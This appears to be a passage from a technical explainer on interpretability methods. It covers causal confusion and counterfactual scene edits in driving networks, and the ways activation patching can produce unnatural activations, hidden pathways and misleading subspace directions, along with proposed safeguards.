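A driving policy can rely on its own past actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive by imitating a person. Its input images include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking well from the light, but when it drives, it brakes only if it is already braking.

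A driving simulator study compared a network that received the car's past positions with one that did not. The network with the history predicted the demonstrations better, but it averaged 6.49 collisions to the other's 3.38 and drove about half as far. Its accuracy at single steps was misleading because the recorded history always came from a competent driver. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) named this the copycat problem. It persists in newer planners, and *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) presents a simulator and a benchmark to test for it.

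This problem affects how experimenters should edit a driving scene. If they remove a pedestrian but keep the recorded speeds, the history still shows a car slowing down. A copycat policy will keep braking, and the pedestrian will seem not to matter. The 2026 study that scales its results by blanking the cameras also keeps the motion history when it removes the object in the model's stated reason. A small response could mean that the stated reason was false or that the history was enough to produce the action. A second pair that keeps the pedestrian but changes the history to steady speed would help distinguish these explanations.

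### Deleting traffic from a recording

Some driving networks receive a list of road users and their positions instead of pictures, so researchers can easily delete a road user from the input. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) asked five people to watch each recorded scene and mark every road user that might influence the car carrying the sensors. A road user counted as relevant if at least one person marked it, and on average 13% of road users did. The researchers then deleted road users that nobody had marked and tested networks that predict the car's path.

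Each network predicts six possible paths, and the error is the average distance between the true path and the closest predicted path. For one network, deleting all the irrelevant road users raised the average error only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres. But the error fell in many scenes and rose in others, so the researchers also averaged the absolute change in each scene, which came to 0.141 metres, or 37.5% of the original error. Across the networks tested, the average absolute change was 25% to 38% of the original error.

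| Road users deleted | Average size of the change in error |
|---|---|
| All relevant ones | 0.145 m |
| All irrelevant ones | 0.131 m |
| As many irrelevant ones as there were relevant ones | 0.051 m |
| All stationary ones | 0.089 m |

The third row is the fairest comparison with the first, and it shows that the networks respond more to relevant road users. Deleting all the irrelevant ones nearly empties the street, which may be unlike most of the training data. Roelofs and colleagues also found that the predicted path sometimes broke the rules of the road after the deletion. They suggest that the networks had used other vehicles to infer where the road was.

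A deletion can also leave the remaining traffic reacting to vehicles that are no longer there. Suppose the car is behind a queue of five vehicles and the first one brakes. The people labelling the scenes did not have to follow such chains, so they would mark only the vehicle directly ahead. After the deletion removes the other four, that vehicle still brakes at the recorded moment, but on an empty road. A network that has learned to expect a hidden hazard in such cases might slow down for that reason.

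The problem grows if the car can drive differently from the recording. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the nuPlan driving benchmark, calls vehicles that repeat their recorded movements non-reactive. If the car brakes where the original driver did not, the vehicle behind may drive into it. nuPlan can replace these vehicles with ones that use a simple rule to keep their distance, although its pedestrians still follow the recording. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) found that learned traffic models cause far fewer collisions than replay when the car departs from the recording.

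Letting other vehicles react to an edit keeps the scene consistent but changes more of it. To find how a network uses one vehicle at one moment, an experimenter should keep the others unchanged and choose a vehicle that none of them is responding to. The experimenter has to let the others react to find how that vehicle affects the whole journey. Their reactions then count as consequences of the edit, just as the loss of a shadow is a consequence of removing a box.

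Deletion also misses duplicated causes. If two pedestrians are blocking the road, removing either one leaves the car waiting. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) therefore starts with an empty road and adds one object at a time, so that each pedestrian alone stops the car. But this method misses causes that only work together, as patching does with AND gates. For example, a parked van may matter only when oncoming traffic prevents the car from going around it. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) still uses deletion, removing each object from a simulated scene to measure its effect on a planner, and then compares those effects with the planner's attention weights.

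### Editing street scenes

Researchers have adapted the generative searches used on portraits to robot and vehicle networks that receive pictures. *STEEX* (Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, 2022) searched for edits that changed a classifier's decision between "move forward" and "stop". The generator kept the outline of every region and changed only its appearance. To turn "forward" into "stop", *STEEX* faded green traffic lights and switched on the brake lights of cars ahead. It also slightly changed the texture of the road, which may mean that the classifier relies on a shortcut.

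A search that keeps every object's outline fixed can't test whether the distance to the next car matters. *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) removed this limit by describing a scene as 40 ellipses, each with a position, size, shape, angle and style. The search can move, restyle or remove an ellipse, and the user can restrict the search to one car. The researchers tested the edits on a classifier deliberately flawed so that cars on the left affected whether it allowed a right turn. Of 20 people who saw the edits, 13 mentioned the left side when describing the classifier, while none of 20 others did.

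Both methods explain classifiers that give yes-or-no answers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) extends scene edits to a planner that outputs a path. A vision-language model examined 1,000 scenes and proposed suitable edits for 615, including 193 green lights turned red, 95 red lights turned green, 145 added pedestrians and 46 added stop signs. In the examples shown, edits that called for a stop shortened the path or added braking, and raised the activation of internal features associated with stopping. Patching could test whether those features cause the braking.

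A repainted light can still conflict with the rest of the scene. If the light turns red while the cars alongside keep driving through the junction, the planner's response will depend on how it weighs the conflicting evidence. A simulator can stop the other cars as well, but the response may then depend on how the simulator renders the scene. *RECAST* (2026) rendered the same vehicles in the same positions by different methods and found that the same planner drove differently. Both members of a pair should therefore use the same rendering method, and a result is more reliable if it also holds with a second one.

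## When valid inputs still give unnatural activations

Activation patching can put a network into a state that no input would produce, even if both inputs in the contrast pair are valid. When Jenner and colleagues patched h4 in the chess example, that square's activation came from the edited board and the other 63 came from the original. Both boards are legal, but perhaps no position produces that mixture.

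### Leaving the circle

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a circle to prove that unnatural mixtures of natural activations are hard to avoid. Suppose a layer has only two activations, and natural inputs produce only points on or inside a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). An experimenter who combines the 1 from each input gets (1, 1). This point is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41, from the centre, well outside the circle, although both original points lie on it.

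Some patches stay inside the region. For example, combining (0.6, 0.1) with (0.2, 0.5) can give (0.6, 0.5), which is 0.78 from the origin. But Grant and colleagues prove that, with enough pairs, some patch will leave any convex region (one without dents or holes) unless the region is a box whose sides line up with the activation axes. In such a box, every value of one activation can occur with every value of the others. Two detectors that both respond to stop signs usually switch on together, so their activations don't fill such a box.

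Grant and colleagues also tested three common methods in language models: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and exchanging trained directions by distributed alignment search (DAS), which Lepori and colleagues used to exchange colours and shapes. With each method, the altered activations differed from natural ones more than natural samples differed from each other. Grant and colleagues add that this alone doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

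They did not measure plain copying of a whole component's activation from one run to another. Measuring at that component would reveal little, because the copied activation comes from a natural run. However, its combination with the activations that the experimenter left in place may be unnatural.

### Harmless and pernicious departures

Grant and colleagues call a departure from natural activations harmless if the rest of the network ignores it. For a departure v, the condition is

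ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every natural activation x

where ψ stands for everything the network computes after the patch. If the next layer uses only the sum of two activations, for example, adding 1 to one of them and subtracting 1 from the other changes nothing. A departure can also be harmless because later layers use only the sign of an activation. Suppose the activation is usually +3 in daylight photographs and +1 in night photographs. Copying +1 into a daylight run may create a new combination, but the sign and the output stay the same.

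A departure from natural activations is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, which is a unit, direction or group of components that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the patch. It is also pernicious if it causes a dormant change, which has no effect in the situations the experimenter tests but alters the decision in others.

Whether a departure from natural activations is a problem depends on the claim. The pathway that produces a behavior matters to a researcher who wants to know how a robot normally recognizes knives, but it may not matter to an engineer who wants to steer the robot away from them.

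### A right answer from an unused unit

Grant and colleagues illustrate a hidden pathway with a toy network. It receives four activations, h₁ to h₄, and computes three units:

- u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers "A" if the three units add up to more than 0, and "B" otherwise. Natural inputs produce only four sets of activations, two for each answer. The average for A minus the average for B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the experimenter adds this difference to each B:

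| Activations | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Patched from (0, 0, 1, 0): (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Patched from (0, 0, 1, 1): (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both patches change the answer to A, but only the patch to (0, 0, 1, 1) works through u₁, which the network uses to recognize A. The patch to (0, 0, 1, 0) works entirely through u₃, which is 0 for every natural input, so it doesn't show how the network tells A from B on natural inputs.

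Grant and colleagues illustrate a dormant change by adding a third answer, C, which depends on u₃ and on a separate context value. When the context value is low, the patch that activates u₃ still gives A. When the context value is 0.9, the patch gives C, although no natural activation in the example would. An experimenter who tested only low context values would miss this.

A possible safeguard is to move a patched activation to the nearest mixture of natural A activations. In this network, both patched activations move to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), halfway between the two natural ones. All three units are 0 there, so the answer returns to B. Grant and colleagues take this to confirm that the effect through u₃ came from leaving the natural range. However, the correction also removes the effect through u₁, so losing an effect this way doesn't prove that a hidden pathway produced it. The average of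 two natural activations is also not necessarily natural.

### The subspace illusion

Instead of replacing a whole activation vector, an experimenter can replace only its position along one direction:

h_new = h + [(h′ − h)·v] v

Patching along a unit vector v replaces the component of the original activation h along v with that of h′, the activation from the other run. This is useful if the direction carries a single feature, such as colour. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show that the patch can succeed even if the network doesn't use that direction.

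Their toy network copies a number x to its output. It computes h = (x, 0, x) and then the output 2h₂ + h₃. The signal passes through h₃, since h₁ has no effect on the output and h₂ is always 0. The activations are (1, 0, 1) for x = 1 and (5, 0, 5) for x = 5. Patching from 5 into 1 along (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces the right output without changing h₃, because it uses the difference in h₁ to give h₂ a value it never has on normal inputs.

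Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the task with John and Mary. They swapped the two names and used DAS to find a direction that carries their order. They first searched inside the feed-forward network in layer 8, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task. This network compresses 3,072 internal activations into 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the independent directions in those activations can't affect its output. They also searched the model's main vector for the last word.

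| Replaced activation | Reduction in the gap between the names' logits | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction in the feed-forward layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its ineffective part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0% |
| Trained direction in the main vector | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
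| Whole main vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A reduction of 100% would leave the two names equally likely on average. In the feed-forward layer, the effect mostly disappeared without the ineffective part of the direction, and replacing the whole layer slightly favored the model's original answer. In the main vector, all three patches worked. The researchers also found a misleading direction after replacing the feed-forward layer's weights with random numbers. They expect such directions in most feed-forward layers between two components that communicate past them.

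### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed DAS, and they see these directions as discoveries about how a network spreads information over many units. They also argue that the test for illusions rules out good explanations. In the toy network, for example, h₃ plainly carries the signal. But removing the ineffective part of its direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching from 5 into 1 with this shorter vector raises the output only to 1.8.

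That objection depends on the vector's length. Makelov and colleagues rescale the vector to length 1. Wu and colleagues say this would make the problem worse, but the patch then gives the correct value, 5. However, it also gives 5 for the misleading direction. Without rescaling, both directions give less than 5, and h₃ does worse (1.8 against 2.6). The test therefore can't distinguish good directions from misleading ones in this network, with or without rescaling.

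Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiments is stronger. They think a patch that changes 4.2% of the answers, in a model that gets 91.6% right, has failed to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so a patch to one that closes almost half the gap matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself. In a further experiment on facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that this training probably produces a direction that only returns the other answer.

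The two groups agree that the feed-forward layer holds hardly any information about name order. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they changed about 70% of answers through the main vector but only 4% through the feed-forward layer. It is still true that changing the answer with a trained direction doesn't show that the network normally uses that direction. The comparison with the whole layer supports this better than the disputed test does. As Makelov and colleagues acknowledge, a layer could still contain two real signals that cancel out, but the result with random weights makes that less likely.

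Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested the warning by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models answered as before. After a successful patch, they switched the pathways off to see whether the patch had needed them. When they used DAS to find a direction that controls the choice between "he" and "she", 81% to 100% of its successes worked mainly through planted pathways, as long as these could push individual units out of their normal range. For the choice between singular and plural verbs, the share was 0.2% to 7% in GPT-2 small and 47% to 76% in the much larger Qwen2.5-7B.

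Experiments with planted pathways don't measure how often such pathways arise on their own. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard methods depended heavily on later units outside their normal range, and none did when the researchers copied whole activations. In one exception, they barred DAS in Qwen2.5-7B from the direction it would normally find and from the main directions of variation, and about 30% of the successes on verbs then showed signs of a hidden pathway. The check also misses nearly all pathways in which every unit stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual.

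For vision networks, the warning applies most directly to the trained exchanges of colours and shapes. Lepori and colleagues used copying from the wrong object as a control, but this doesn't rule out a misleading direction, because even a misleading direction depends on variation that matches the right colour, which the wrong object doesn't supply.

### Whether smaller edits help

Closer inputs should reduce the problem. Let δ_M be the difference between the two runs in the patched component, and δ_B the difference in everything that bypasses it. The patched state differs from one run by δ_M and from the other by δ_B, so its distance from the nearest natural state is at most the size of the smaller difference. On the circle, points at 40° and 50° can produce a patched point 1.08 from the centre, compared with 1.41 for points at 0° and 90°.

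But a short distance is no guarantee. In Grant and colleagues' toy network, u₃ sits exactly at its threshold for both natural A activations, so a tiny push can switch it on. A small edit to the input can also cause a large change inside the network. For example, the chess edits alter only one piece but make Leela reject a move it had favoured.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, provide related evidence from language models. They measure how much a component's effect depends on the rest of the network:

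interaction = clean − denoised − noised + contrast

Each term is the output of one run. For the stop-sign detectors joined by an AND, the interaction is 4 + 4 + 4 − 4 = 8. For an OR it is −8, and for an average it is 0. The researchers prove that the size of the interaction is at most ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × curvature, where curvature measures how far the later layers are from linear. Halving both differences therefore cuts this limit to a quarter or less.

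They then ranked GPT-2 small's attention heads by noising and by denoising. On the name task, the two rankings correlated at 0.919 when the contrast sentence swapped the names, but only at 0.509 when it used unrelated names. For verb pairs that differed in one word, the correlation was 0.996. Closer pairs gave more consistent rankings, but this doesn't show that their activations were more natural, because an AND gate produces a large interaction without any hidden pathway.

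There is no known direct measurement of this effect in image or game networks. In chess, small edits to a position located more than random positions did. This fits the geometric argument, but random positions also differ in more ways that matter to the decision, which could also explain the result. Huang and Chang's counting pictures would allow a cleaner test. An experimenter could remove one square or several, patch the same tile each time, and measure how far the whole layer's activations are from those produced by real pictures.

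### Penalties and larger patches

Because DAS trains its directions, an experimenter can penalize unnatural results during training. Grant and colleagues collect natural activations that have the features the patched activation ought to have, and average them. The penalty for a patched activation ĥ and the average h̄ is

½‖ĥ − h̄‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h̄)

In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing the success rate. On an artificial task with ten classes, training with only a version of the penalty gave a distance of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS. In a further test, the trained directions worked better on new classes. However, the average may be unnatural too, like the midpoint in the toy network, and Grant and colleagues stress that a smaller distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways.

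Liu and Chen instead penalized unusual activity in later layers of GPT-2 small. On the "he" or "she" task, the penalty cut the share of successes that ran mainly through the visible planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the overall success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when the search had no access to the genuine direction, at least 92% of the remaining successes still relied on planted pathways. Neither penalty helps when activations are simply copied, because copying involves no training.

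Makelov and colleagues recommend patching at bottlenecks such as the main vector, where less information can bypass the patch. In the extreme case, an experimenter could replace a complete layer at every position. This would avoid mixing the two runs, because later layers would receive exactly what they received in the other run. But the patch would always reproduce the other run's output, so it couldn't locate anything within the layer. Replacing one token's whole vector is a compromise, since the vector is natural by itself but later layers still combine it with tokens from the original run.

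### Measuring what happens after the patch

Some software warns experimenters about unusual activations. *reward-lens* uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation lies from the average in units of its normal variation:

D = √[(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)]

Here a is the patched activation, μ is the average natural activation, and Σ is the covariance of natural activations. The software flags any D above 2. A typical vector of 768 normally distributed numbers has a D of about √768, or 28, so this limit, which is reasonable for a single number, would flag nearly everything unless the software rescales D. The software also labels a flagged activation pernicious if patching it has at least 10% of the full effect. Components that the network really uses have large effects too, so this rule doesn't distinguish them from hidden pathways.

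Liu and Chen found that distance from natural activations at the patched site can be worse than guessing at identifying false successes. They scored each measure by how well it separated false successes, which needed a planted pathway, from genuine ones, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. On the "he" or "she" task, two measures of distance from nearby natural activations scored between 0.21 and 0.46. The false successes were often closer to natural activations than the genuine ones.

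Their alternative is to rerun the patched network while keeping each later unit within the range it had in natural runs with the same answer. If much of the decision disappears, it depended on abnormal activity. In the toy network, this would set u₃ back to 0 and remove one false success, but it would leave u₁ at 0.25 and keep the other. In the language models, the test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed units out of range. When every unit stayed in range, it scored only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. An experimenter could apply the same test to an image classifier, which has plenty of natural runs for each answer.

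### A second kind of pair

Heimersheim and Nanda advise testing a range of contrast inputs. A hidden pathway that opens for one mixture of activations may stay closed for another. If a component matters both when the contrast photograph has no stop sign and when it has a different sign in the same place, a hidden pathway is less likely to explain the effect. If the results differ, that doesn't by itself mean one of them is false, because the network may use the component for only one of the two distinctions.

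Both kinds of pair leave the rest of the network in its original state, so they can also share a fault. Adding a pair that differs in other respects but not in the feature under test, like the two mazes with cheese in the same place, helps show how much of the effect has another cause.
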